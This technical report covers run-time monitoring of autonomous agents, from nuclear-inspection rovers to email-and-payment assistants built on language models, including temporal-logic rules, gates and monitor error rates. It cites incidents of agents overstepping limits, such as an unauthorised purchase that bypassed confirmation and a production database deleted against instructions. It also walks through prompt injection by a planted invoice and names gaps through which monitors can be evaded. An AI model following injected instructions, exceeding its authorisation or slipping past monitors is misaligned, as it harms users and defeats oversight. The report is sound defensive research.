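# Run-time monitoring of autonomous agents: detecting failures and intrusions, and using what the monitors find

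## What a run-time monitor is and what it watches for

A run-time monitor watches a system while it works and checks, event by event, whether its behaviour is still acceptable. The systems in this report are autonomous agents, which choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step, so there may be nobody watching when one goes wrong. A delivery drone is an agent, and so is a language model that books travel by calling software tools. The two have almost no parts in common, but their monitors work on the same kind of input.

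A run-time monitor works from a trace, the time-ordered record of the agent's observable events, such as messages, sensor readings and tool calls. *RuleRunner technical report* (Perotti and Boella, 2013) gives the usual definition of a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. It can do this offline, from a recording, or online, while the trace is still growing and the verdict can still be used to change how the run ends.

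Checking only an agent's final answer can miss failures that the trace would show. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether tool-using agents follow procedure, illustrates this with two runs that end in the same answer, so both would pass a check of the output. In one run the agent searched for and read files that support the answer, while in the other it retrieved nothing.

### Two agents to keep in mind

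A hypothetical assistant, built on a language model, reads its user's email, sends replies and makes payments through tools. The user asks it to pay the month's invoices, but only into accounts on an approved list, and to ask before paying more than 500 euros. It opens the messages, picks out the amounts and account numbers, and requests the payments one at a time. The assistant could fail by making a large payment without asking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar real case in its list of recent incidents. OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without authorisation, bypassing the user's confirmation.

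The other agent is a rover that inspects a nuclear site, which researchers have built at least in simulation. *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (Cardoso, Ferrando and Fisher, 2022) describes a four-wheeled vehicle that drives between inspection points, called waypoints, measures the radiation at each and uses a camera to look for leaking barrels and pipes. If a reading reaches 250, an arbitrary figure chosen for the demonstration, the rover must stop its inspection and drive to the entrance for decontamination. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) uses a version with 12 waypoints, in which readings are green below 120, orange from 120 up to 250, and red at 250 or above.

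### From a rule to a verdict

A program cannot check an instruction like "Leave when radiation is too high" until it is turned into a specification, which is a written, machine-checkable statement of what behaviour is allowed or required. Writing a specification forces choices that the English left open, and it can easily produce a second rule that conflicts with the first. In plain English, Luckcuck and colleagues require the rover to keep inspecting as long as the radiation level is not "red", but their formal contract for its decision-making component sends it to the exit on red or orange. At an orange reading, such as 180, the rover cannot obey both. A monitor built from the contract will enforce the contract, even if the engineers intended something else.

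Given a specification, the monitor issues a verdict on the trace so far. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation of the run could meet the specification, "satisfied" if every continuation would meet it, and "undecided" otherwise. Bollig (2026) explains in *Runtime Verification* that "undecided" is unavoidable because the monitor has only the beginning of a run that may go on indefinitely, and often receives only some of the events. Engineers commonly write these specifications in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. Detectors that learn from past runs usually produce a score instead, which rises as behaviour becomes more unusual.

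One recorded run of the rover shows the verdicts arriving. At 10.4 seconds the rover receives a command to move to a waypoint, at 15.6 it begins the inspection, and at 16.1 the sensor returns a reading of 257. It now has ten seconds to leave. After each of these events the verdict is undecided. The next move command comes at 30.2 seconds, about 14 seconds after the reading, and the monitor reports a fault. (Cardoso and colleagues write their properties as descriptions of bad events, so in their tables "satisfied" means that the monitor has found one.)

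The ten seconds ran out at 26.1, but the verdict came four seconds later because the property compares the time of the reading with the time of the next move command. So if the rover broke down beside the source and no further command came, this monitor would never reach a verdict.

### Faults, failures and intrusions

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish what is broken from the harm it causes, a distinction that everyday speech blurs. Most of the engineering literature follows their usage. A failure is a visible departure from correct service, and a fault is its cause or presumed cause. An error is a wrong internal state that comes between the two and has not yet had any outward effect, and may never have one.

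If the rover's radiation sensor drifts out of calibration, the drift is the fault. The error is the reading of 90 that the software stores when the true value is 260, and the failure comes when the rover stays where it is. A monitor that relies on the same sensor will also receive 90 and raise no alarm.

An intrusion is a deliberate act by an outsider that changes what the agent senses, decides or does. In the rover simulation, the attacker alters the destination between the decision-making component and the route planner, and the monitor catches this by comparing the destination in the command with the one the planner received. A software bug could produce the same mismatch. Cardoso and colleagues accept, following earlier work on drones, that run-time events alone cannot establish that an attack took place.

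The typical intrusion against the assistant is prompt injection. An outsider plants instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. For example, an invoice might say that the supplier's bank details have changed and that this month's payment should go to a new account. An attacker who knows the user's email address can send such an invoice without needing a password.

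### Why testing beforehand leaves cases over

Engineers test agents before releasing them, and for some systems they can also use model checking, which explores every state of a mathematical model of the system to establish whether a property always holds. This requires an accurate model. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) says that one is hard to build for a rover in a nuclear facility because the environment changes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls such whole-system checking currently impractical for software that contains a large language model. A monitor can work without a model of the system because it examines only what the system actually does.

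*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) lists five assumptions behind ordinary testing that agents break, and the assistant breaks all of them. The same request can produce different tool calls the second time. Memory, planning and tools can each pass their own tests and still fail in combination. An instruction such as "use tools safely" does not reduce to a list of inputs and correct outputs. Anyone can write to the inbox, so the assistant does not work in a fixed environment like that of a test. Its behaviour also drifts over the months as its memory fills up and its developer updates the model.

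Much of this is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which people built a system and those in which they use it. It affects monitors as well as agents, so a detector trained on last year's runs may misclassify this year's.

The five mismatches come from argument rather than measurement, but some evidence points the same way. Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which includes behaving the same way twice and coping with a tool that times out. They excluded deliberate attacks. They also note that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and that its makers, like Operator's, had judged their agent capable in internal assessments.

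A monitor checks only the current run and gives no assurance about future runs, so it can't replace testing. Luckcuck and colleagues check the rover's components in advance, using whatever method suits each one, and then add monitors as a "safety net", which seems the right way to think of them.

### Where the monitor sits

A monitor can be part of the agent's own program, where it has access to internal state that no outside observer receives. But a crash or an intruder that disables the agent may disable the monitor too. When the agent is a language model, another risk is relying on the agent's own assurances. Ferrando (2026) points out in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a model's statement that someone approved an action is not evidence of approval.

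The rover's monitor is a separate program that runs alongside the agent and reads the messages passing between the rover's software components. Cardoso and colleagues measured almost no slowdown from it in simulation, and they did not need to go into the agent's code. But a monitor in this position can only report a bad command, not block it.

A gate holds each of the agent's actions until there is a verdict, then allows, blocks or replaces it. For the assistant, the developers would wrap the payment tool so that every request goes to the monitor before it goes to the bank. The gate cannot check a call that reaches the bank by an unwrapped route.

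Designers who use gates must also distinguish an attempt from its effect. If the gate blocks a payment, no money moves, but the attempt still belongs in the trace. Ferrando describes how overlooking this distinction can make a gate refuse good payments. A monitor for the rule "never request an unapproved payment" correctly stays at "violated" after one blocked request, so a gate that blocks whenever the verdict is "violated" will refuse every later payment.

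Waiting for a monitor's verdict takes time, though how much the delay matters depends on the agent. Luckcuck and colleagues report that RoboSC, a tool that adds rule-enforcing controllers to robots, lengthened the average control cycle by about 957 per cent, but this added only 33.5 microseconds, which is negligible for a rover.

### What happens around an alarm

An alarm does not fix the problem, so the full sequence is to observe, judge, find the cause, respond, and store what was learned. In the example of the invoice with false bank details, the gate records that the assistant read the message and then requested a payment (observe). The account is not on the approved list, so the verdict is "violated" (judge). The assistant may have misread a digit, the supplier may have changed banks, or someone may have planted the line. Tracing the number back to the text of the message rules out a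 misreading, and a phone call to the supplier shows which of the other two explanations is right (find the cause).

The right response depends on the answer. If the supplier has moved banks, the user updates the list and the payment goes through. If the line was an injection, the message goes into quarantine and somebody should check what else the assistant did after reading it. Either way, the incident goes into the knowledge base, the store of models, beliefs, rules and past incidents that the agent or its supervisor consults later. The steps do not always come in this order. For example, a gate has to block or allow the payment within moments, before anyone has telephoned the supplier.

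Researchers at first worked on separate parts of this sequence. Intrusion detection goes back to the 1980s. Axelsson (2000) cites proposals from 1988 to combine its two main methods, matching the signatures of known attacks and flagging unusual behaviour. Fault diagnosis aboard spacecraft followed in the 1990s, and Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, write that spacecraft monitoring work from 1997 and 1998 faced the same problems as their work on robot teams. The name "runtime verification", for checking running programs against formal specifications, comes from a 2001 workshop. From 2003, researchers on self-managing software combined the parts into a single cycle, the MAPE-K loop (monitor, analyse, plan, execute, over shared knowledge).

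### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A monitor can flag a run that was fine or fail to flag one that wasn't. In a made-up example, the assistant completes 1,000 runs, and someone later determines whether each one was fine.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure or intrusion | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Acceptable run | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of failures and intrusions that the monitor does not flag (4 out of 20, or 20 per cent). The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable runs that it flags (49 out of 980, or 5 per cent). The base rate is the share of all runs that contain a failure or intrusion (20 out of 1,000, or 2 per cent).

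At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, 49 of the 65 alarms are false, about three in every four, because the base rate is low. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that this is why the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detector. However, authors do not always use "false alarm rate" in the same sense. Wilkins and colleagues use it for the share of alarms that are false, which was 86 per cent in a study they cite of a children's intensive care unit. That figure is comparable to the 49 out of 65 in the table, not to the 5 per cent.

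## Turning written rules into monitors

Engineers who want to generate a monitor directly from a written rule usually write the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL) or one of its descendants. Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for stating how a program should behave over time. Software can translate an LTL formula into a monitor, and the translation also shows which rules a monitor can check.

### Always, eventually and until

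LTL treats a run as an endless sequence of moments. At each moment some basic statements are true and the rest are false. For the invoice-paying assistant, "transfer" is true when it requests a transfer, and "approval" is true when the user approves one. Formulas combine such statements using "not", "and" and "or", together with operators for time:

- "Always p" (G p) is true if p holds now and at every later moment.
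- "Eventually p" (F p) is true if p holds now or at some later moment.
- "p until q" (p U q) is true if q holds now or at some later moment, and p holds at every moment before then.

The rule "no transfer before an approval" becomes the formula "(not transfer) until approval". Strictly, the formula also requires that an approval eventually arrive, which the English rule does not. The monitor gives the same verdicts with or without this requirement, because no finite record can show that an approval will never come.

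*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) defines the verdicts "satisfied", "violated" and "undecided" for LTL formulas. Three short traces of the assistant each produce a different verdict.

| Trace so far | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read email, read email | Undecided | Either an approval or a transfer could come next |
| Read email, request transfer | Violated | No later approval can come before that transfer |
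| Read email, receive approval | Satisfied | Whatever happens next, the approval came first |

Earlier versions of LTL for finite traces had only two truth values, so the first trace had to count as either a success or a failure. Bauer and colleagues consider this misleading, because a tester needs to know whether a rule is settled or may still be violated.

The third trace also shows a weakness in the rule. After one approval, the verdict is permanently "satisfied", even if the assistant then empties the account. Fixing this requires a more expressive logic that can compare the payee in the approval with the payee in the transfer.

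### From a formula to an automaton

The monitor that Bauer and colleagues construct is an automaton, a set of states with arrows between them, in which each event moves the monitor along one arrow. They get there through a different kind of automaton, the Büchi automaton, which reads endless sequences and accepts those that pass through certain marked states infinitely often. The construction goes as follows:

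1. Build two Büchi automata, one that accepts every run satisfying the formula and one that accepts every run violating it.
2. In each automaton, find the live states, those from which at least one endless continuation would still lead to acceptance.
3. Feed both automata the events received so far. If the first has no live state left, no continuation can satisfy the formula and the verdict is "violated". If the second has none left, the verdict is "satisfied". If both still have one, the verdict is "undecided".
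4. Combine the two into a single machine that is always in exactly one state, label each state with its verdict, and merge states that behave alike.

For the transfer rule, this leaves three states. The monitor starts in "undecided" and stays there while neither event occurs. A transfer before any approval takes it to "violated", an approval takes it to "satisfied", and no arrow leads out of either. While the agent runs, the monitor only has to look up one arrow per event, and it reports each verdict at the first event that settles it.

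Steps 1 and 4 can each increase the automaton's size exponentially, so in the worst case the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For some formulas, no smaller automaton of this kind exists. Rules that people write in practice tend to produce much smaller monitors. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a published collection of common specification patterns, and almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

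Another method, formula progression, rewrites the formula after every event into whatever the rest of the run must satisfy. "(Not transfer) until approval" becomes "true" after an approval, becomes "false" after a transfer, and stays the same after any other event. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that progression yields the same three verdicts, provided that the software can recognise when a rewritten formula has become trivially true or false. Simplifiers that recognise every such case can be slow, and fast ones can miss some.

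Monitoring the parts of a formula separately and combining their verdicts can leave the result undecided even when the whole formula is certain to be true. For example, "eventually p, or eventually not p" is true before any event has arrived, because p must be either true or false at the first moment, but each half on its own is still undecided.

### Rules that never get a verdict

Amjad and colleagues conclude that no run-time monitor will ever be useful for the property "every request is eventually answered", written in LTL as G(request → F answer). After any finite trace, the run violates the rule if only requests arrive from then on, and satisfies it if only answers arrive. Both continuations remain possible however many events the monitor has seen, so its verdict stays "undecided" forever.

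A rule is monitorable if a monitor for it can reach a verdict, but researchers disagree about how much to require. The start of a run is called a "good prefix" if it settles that the rule is satisfied, a "bad prefix" if it settles that the rule is violated, and an "ugly prefix" if no further events can settle the rule either way. Under the weak definition, a rule is monitorable if it has at least one good or bad prefix. Bauer and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the rule must have no ugly prefix, so that a verdict remains possible whatever has happened so far.

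The rule "the second event is a login, or heartbeat signals keep recurring for ever" illustrates the difference. If the second event is a login, the monitor reports "satisfied". Otherwise, the verdict depends on whether heartbeats keep recurring for ever, which no finite trace can settle. The rule is weakly monitorable, but its monitor may become useless after two events.

The strict definition is better for engineers who merge rules. Amjad and colleagues show that joining two strictly monitorable rules with "and" always gives another strictly monitorable rule, whereas joining two weakly monitorable rules can give one that never gets a verdict. But the strict definition guarantees only that a verdict remains possible. The transfer rule meets the definition, yet a run with neither a transfer nor an approval never gets a verdict.

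### What a deadline changes

Adding a time limit to the request rule makes its violations detectable. If every request must get an answer within K steps, a trace with K steps and no answer after a request is a bad prefix.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, give a simple automaton for rules of this kind. It idles until a request arrives without an immediate answer, then starts a countdown at K. An answer sends it back to idle, each step without one lowers the count, and when the count runs out the automaton enters a violation state that it can't leave. One of their traffic rules requires a car to start moving within 100 control cycles, or ten seconds, once the light is green and the way is clear. (Read literally, their transition table accepts an answer one step after the deadline. This hardly matters when K is 100, but their rule for stopping at a red light sets K at 2.)

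Every control cycle counts as a step, so the countdown expires even if the car does nothing. Cardoso and colleagues' rover monitor had no such countdown, so its alarm would never have gone off if the rover had broken down beside the source.

Step counts can be wrong when the monitor receives only some of the events. In an example by Ferrando, an agent that repairs computer systems needs an approval no more than six steps old before it makes a destructive change. The monitor counts only the steps it receives, so if a developer filters out diagnostic events to reduce the load, an old approval will appear more recent than it is and the monitor may let the change through.

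### Sensor values and the distance from violation

LTL formulas are built from statements that are true or false, but a radiation sensor produces numbers. Signal temporal logic (STL) allows formulas to contain inequalities over measured values, such as "reading < 250", and adds time bounds to the operators. For example, F[0,10] means "at some point within the next ten seconds".

Numbers also allow a finer verdict. Robustness is the signed distance from violation: positive while the run satisfies the rule, negative once it violates it, and larger in size the further the value is from the limit. If the rover's rule is that the reading must stay below 250, the robustness at each moment is 250 minus the reading. A reading of 90 gives 160, a reading of 180 gives 70, and the 257 in the recorded run gives −7. At exactly 250 the robustness is zero, and the sign alone doesn't show which side of the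 rule the rover is on. (Here it is a violation, since the rule says "below".)

For a whole run, "always" takes the smallest value and "eventually" takes the largest. Under "always below 250", a run with readings of 90, 180 and 257 has a robustness of 70 after the first two readings and −7 after the third. An engineer who wants an early warning can set the alarm at a positive margin. The rover's orange level, which starts at 120, is a margin of 130.

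A margin works less well when one rule covers several quantities. Wang and colleagues criticise REDriver, an earlier monitor for self-driving cars, for applying one threshold to numbers that may be speeds in kilometres per hour or distances in metres, so that a margin of 0.4 means something different in each case. When they ran REDriver at the thresholds its developers had used, it gave no advance warning at 0.4 in three of seven driving scenarios.

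### Monitors for insulin pumps and cars

An artificial pancreas measures a patient's blood glucose and controls an insulin pump. Whether a pump command is dangerous depends on the patient's state when it is issued, so a fixed limit on the command, or on glucose alone, is a poor rule. In *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues write STL rules that pair a command with the context that makes it unsafe. According to one rule, keeping the pump at its current rate will lead to dangerously low glucose within a set time if glucose is below target and falling while the insulin still active in the body is above a threshold and not decreasing. The monitor raises the alarm as soon as the command and these conditions occur together, without waiting for glucose to become dangerously low.

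They wrote 12 such rules for the pancreas and six for adaptive cruise control. Experts chose which variables mattered and in which direction, but left many thresholds blank. To fill them in, the researchers injected faults into simulated controllers, for example by freezing a value or setting it to its maximum, and collected the runs that ended in a hazard. An optimiser then set each threshold so that the hazardous examples only just satisfied the danger rule, using robustness to measure the margin.

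The tests covered 8,820 simulated runs on each of two pancreas simulators and 4,800 on OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. Without a monitor, 34 to 40 per cent of the runs on each simulator ended in a hazard. The table gives results for one of the pancreas simulators and for OpenPilot. F1 combines misses and false alarms into one score, which reaches 1 only when a monitor has neither.

| System | Monitor | False alarm rate | Miss rate | F1 |
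|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas | General medical guidelines | 2% | 32% | 0.72 |
| Pancreas | Context rules, thresholds not learned | 1% | 30% | 0.81 |
| Pancreas | Context rules, thresholds learned | 1% | 2% | 0.96 |
| Driving | Prediction from a model of the car | 1% | 90% | 0.17 |
| Driving | Context rules, thresholds not learned | 29% | 12% | 0.66 |
| Driving | Context rules, thresholds learned | under 1% | 5% | 0.97 |

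These rates count individual time samples rather than whole runs, and an alarm shortly before a hazard counts as correct. The average warning came about 100 minutes ahead for the pancreas and two to three seconds ahead for the car.

Much of the improvement came from the thresholds, and setting them well required examples of failure. When Zhou and colleagues fitted them to fault-free pancreas runs, the miss rate was 27 per cent, compared with 2 per cent when they used faulty runs. Thresholds fitted to one group of patients and tested on others gave 8 per cent misses and 8 per cent false alarms, while those fitted to each patient gave no misses and 1 per cent false alarms. Developers of a new kind of agent will seldom have that much data on how it fails.

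The context rules did not always score highest. On the driving task a neural network scored 0.99, and on the second pancreas simulator a monitor that predicted glucose from a physiological model scored 0.96, almost level with the rules at 0.97. A stronger argument for the rules than their scores is that an engineer can read them. The high scores are also somewhat less convincing because the same software injected the training and test faults, and because the design assumes that the monitor receives sound sensor data.

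### Rules that compare data

For the assistant, the useful rule is more specific than "no transfer before an approval". It is that every payment must follow an approval for this particular payee within the previous 24 hours. LTL has no way to express "this particular payee" short of writing a separate formula for every payee in advance. First-order metric temporal logic adds variables that stand for data, the quantifiers "for every" and "there exists", and time bounds. In this logic the rule reads:

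G ∀p. (pay(p) → O[0,24h] approve(p))

Here p stands for any payee, and O ("once") means at some point in the past, in this case within the last 24 hours. Suppose the user approves a payee called Acme at 9:00 on Monday. A payment to Acme at 15:00 that day satisfies the rule. A payment to another payee, Birch, at 16:00 violates it because nobody has approved Birch. A payment to Acme at 10:00 on Tuesday also violates it because the approval is 25 hours old. The plain LTL monitor would have reported "satisfied" at 9:00 on Monday and allowed all three payments.

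To check the rule, a monitor keeps a table of the latest approval time for each payee. It updates the table at each approval, looks up the payee at each payment, and can delete entries more than 24 hours old. The memory it needs therefore grows with the number of payees approved in a day, whereas the automaton for the simpler rule never needs more than three states.

Ferrando tested what happens when the data linking two events go missing. An agent had to obtain approval for a computer incident before sending a report on that incident. The test contained eight requests to send a report, six of them unsafe. When each event carried its incident's label, the monitors blocked all six and allowed the other two. When the labels were erased, an approval for incident A also covered a report on incident B, and one unsafe report went out. In a third set-up, the temporal monitor received no approval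 events and blocked both safe reports.

Researchers have started to write such rules for language-model agents. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies first-order metric temporal logic to recorded tool calls. In *AgentLTL*, developers write temporal rules directly in terms of the names and arguments of an agent's tools, so the rules don't have to be translated from English. Each recorded call supplies the facts a rule refers to.

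Some rules also require arithmetic, such as *SoK*'s example of a limit on the false alarm rate over a rolling window. A yes-or-no logic has no natural way to compute a rate, so a monitor for such a rule needs either a first-order logic that can count and average or a language for calculating over streams of data.

An agent usually has several kinds of rules, which don't all have to be written in the same logic. Ferrando's software passes the same events to different monitors, gives each only the fields it needs, and blocks an action if any required monitor rejects it. In one experiment, a temporal monitor checked that approvals and backups were recent, and an ordinary program checked the destination and text of outgoing reports. The test runs contained 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. Each monitor alone missed two unsafe requests, but together they blocked all six. No configuration blocked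 a safe request. Ferrando constructed the requests so that each monitor would have something to catch, so the result shows that the monitors can work together but not how often they would fail in practice.

### Predicting a violation

A monitor built from an LTL formula reports a violation only once the violation is certain, which is too late to help with a rule like "never collide with another vehicle". The pancreas and driving monitors warned earlier because experts had written the danger signs into their rules. ProbGuard, also called Pro2Guard, instead uses past traces to estimate how likely a violation is from the agent's current state. Wang and colleagues contrast it with rule systems such as AgentSpec, which react when a violation has happened or is imminent.

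The estimate comes from a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. Experts choose a few true-or-false statements that matter for safety, and each combination of true and false values becomes a state. ProbGuard then counts how often each state followed another in past traces. In an example from Wang and colleagues, when a household robot was in the kitchen with the stove off, the next state was "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, which gives a probability of about 17 per cent.

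Rare transitions may not appear in the traces. ProbGuard can avoid treating them as impossible by adding one to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible. If a state has two possible successors and all 28 recorded visits led to the same one, the other gets a probability of 1/30 instead of zero.

A small example with invented numbers shows the next step. When the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen, it turns the stove off with probability 0.7, which ends the danger, and leaves the room with probability 0.3. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.8 and stays away too long with probability 0.2. Let k be the probability of an eventual violation starting from the kitchen, and let a be the same probability starting from outside. Then

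k = 0.3a and a = 0.2 + 0.8k,

which gives k ≈ 0.08 and a ≈ 0.26. The probability of staying safe is thus 92 per cent in the kitchen and 74 per cent outside. With a threshold of 90 per cent, ProbGuard would intervene as soon as the robot left the room, before it had broken any rule.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model, in seven scenarios that ended in a violation. They also ran it on safe scenarios to measure false alarms. The table shows the average warning time in seconds for four of the seven violation scenarios at three thresholds. A higher threshold makes the monitor quicker to intervene.

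| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light (one of three scenarios) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Collision, first scenario | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, second scenario | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Safe scenarios flagged | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, means very little because it comes from the setting that flagged every safe scenario, and a monitor that always raises the alarm will always raise it early. The 0.3 column is the right one for judging ProbGuard, and its results are mixed. ProbGuard gave more than six seconds of warning in four of the seven scenarios and less than one second in the other three. In the red-light scenario shown, it gave 0.01 seconds of warning, less than the roughly 0.1 seconds it took to compute its estimate.

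The second test used simulated household tasks and an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Without a monitor, 40.6 per cent of runs were unsafe and 59.4 per cent completed the task. When ProbGuard halted the agent at a threshold of 0.9, 2.6 per cent were unsafe, but completion dropped to 10.4 per cent. When it instead added a warning to the agent's prompt and let it reconsider, 14.1 per cent were unsafe and 47.7 per cent completed the task. The warning seems more useful than halting, but about one run in seven was still unsafe, so it can't be the only safeguard for anything dangerous.

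Wang and colleagues also derive how many traces would guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. The number is 185 to 1,016 for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. They used 30 traces per scenario or task, so the guarantee does not apply to the results above.

More traces would not fix a poor choice of states. Wang and colleagues motivate ProbGuard with a rule against leaving the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on, and they point out that the risk grows the longer the robot is away. But their states for this rule record only whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. A robot that left one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago are in the same state, so ProbGuard assigns them the same risk. A countdown, which they use in their traffic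 rules, would separate the two, but it would also add more states and more transitions to estimate.

### Comparing runs, and rules nobody wrote

Every monitor described so far checks one run at a time, but some requirements concern more than one run. For example, "Text from strangers must not influence which accounts the assistant pays" holds if the assistant makes the same payments with a stranger's email in the inbox as it does without it. A single trace records only one of those two runs, so no automaton that reads it can determine whether the requirement holds. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties. Another example is the consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured, which is whether an agent behaves the same way twice.

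A developer can run a second copy of the assistant without the suspicious email and compare the payments, but this takes roughly twice the compute. The comparison is also inconclusive for language models, which may act differently on the second run even when the inbox is the same. It then takes many runs to tell whether the email influenced the payments or they differed by chance, and a gate should have allowed or blocked the payment by then.

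The other gap is missing or wrongly written rules. Language models have not been good at formalising rules so far. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and identifies specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language-model translations from English into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. The exact figures may not carry over to temporal logic, and the review rates the certainty of most of its main findings as very low. The danger it describes probably does carry over, because a mistranslated rule can still be a valid formula, and a monitor built from it will then give definite verdicts about the wrong thing.

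Even a correct set of rules covers only what its writers thought of. If the assistant answers a stranger's email with the user's home address, every payment rule in this section would allow the message, because the assistant has neither requested a transfer nor paid anyone.

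## What the record of behaviour has to contain

A monitor can check a rule only if the trace contains the events the rule refers to. For example, it can't check that every payment follows an approval for the same payee if the assistant's software records payments but not approvals. Instrumentation means capturing events and passing them to the monitor.

### Capturing a robot's messages

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs, known as nodes, exchange messages over named channels, known as topics. One node publishes a message to a topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives it. Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues, in *ROSMonitoring*, present a tool that inserts a monitor between nodes without changing the nodes' own code. In their simplest example, a "talker" node sends messages to a "listener" on the topic "chatter":

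1. The engineer lists the topics to watch in a configuration file, with the type of message on each and whether the monitor should only log messages or also filter out bad ones.
2. The tool redirects the talker to a new topic, "chatter_mon". The listener doesn't subscribe to this topic, so the two nodes can no longer communicate directly.
3. The monitor subscribes to "chatter_mon", converts each message to a standard text format and sends it to a separate program that checks the rule.
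4. If the message is acceptable, the monitor republishes it on "chatter" and the listener receives it. Otherwise the monitor drops it. It logs the message either way.

In a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover, this filter dropped any command to turn at a speed above 10 or to drive straight at a speed above 15. The researchers chose these limits by testing when the rover might roll over. An engineer who only wants a log can skip the second step, because the monitor can subscribe to the original topic like any other node.

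A rule may refer to information that the robot does not publish on any topic. In the nuclear inspection rover, the belief about which waypoint the rover had reached was held only in the decision-making component, so Luckcuck and colleagues had to add code that published it before their monitors could check it.

### Capturing tool calls and activations

An agent built on a language model produces events in several places, including the workflow software on the developer's machine and the connections to outside tools. Ferrando gives these events a common format with an identifier, a source, a kind, a time and data such as a tool's arguments or result. Each event can also have a phase, which shows whether it is a request waiting for a decision or a finished call.

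Monitors seldom need every field, and for privacy they often shouldn't have them all. According to Ferrando, a developer can remove data if and only if all possible runs that look identical to the monitor require the same verdict. Erasing incident labels in his test broke this condition because it made "approve A, then report A" look the same as "approve A, then report B".

Developers who run the language model on their own hardware can also record its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. A model with 80 layers that each output 8,192 numbers produces about 655,000 numbers per token (a word or part of a word), or 1.3 megabytes at two bytes per number, so it is more practical to read a few layers and keep only a score computed from them. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet generally don't supply activations, so many developers have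 only the messages and tool calls.

### What the recording costs

Ferrando and Cardoso's team measured the overhead of the ROS monitor with ten nodes, each publishing on its own topic. The rule was trivial and every message satisfied it, so nearly all the overhead came from handling the messages.

| Messages per second | One monitor | Ten monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Negligible | Negligible |
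| 5,000 | About 270% slower | About 9% slower |
| 10,000 | Can't keep up | Can't keep up |

Each message arrived less than a millisecond late at the lowest rate, but the delay could reach several seconds at 5,000 messages a second, which is far too long for a moving robot. The monitor sends messages to the rule-checking program one at a time to preserve their order, so a queue builds up when they arrive faster than the program can check them. Giving each topic its own monitor shortens the queue, but a rule that spans two topics, such as one requiring the robot to leave within ten seconds of a high radiation reading, still needs one monitor that receives both.

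Recording alone can add much less delay. *Message Flow Analysis with Complex Causal Links for Distributed ROS 2 Systems* (2022) reports an average delay of 0.0033 milliseconds per message for ros2_tracing, a tool that logs ROS activity but does not check rules or hold messages back. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) advises teams to decide how much extra load they can accept before choosing a monitoring method.

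For language-model agents, the delay from monitoring hardly matters, because the model often takes seconds to choose its next action. Ferrando's instrumentation and one monitor lengthened a minimal one-step workflow from 0.22 to 1.33 milliseconds. Eight monitors on a single tool raised the time per call from 0.30 to 1.17 milliseconds. These monitors returned a verdict immediately, so the figures exclude the time needed to check a real rule. Checking can also be fast. Kekatos and colleagues found that MonPoly, an existing monitor for first-order temporal logic, processed at least 52,000 events a second in under 15 megabytes of memory.

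### Replaying recorded attacks

A bigger problem is that these agents' records often lack the events that useful rules refer to. Kekatos and colleagues showed this by running MonPoly on recorded runs from two public collections, AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo tests agents on banking, travel, office and chat tasks, with prompt injections planted in some runs. STAC contains 483 attacks, each a chain of tool calls in which every call before the last looks harmless on its own.

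The researchers wrote five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending information out
- operating a device or changing a setting

The AgentDojo data came from runs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with no defence in place. Attackers targeted 6,680 of these runs and succeeded in 1,931. Another 123 runs were benign.

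| Runs | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Chat (Slack) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| STAC | 71.8% | No benign runs |

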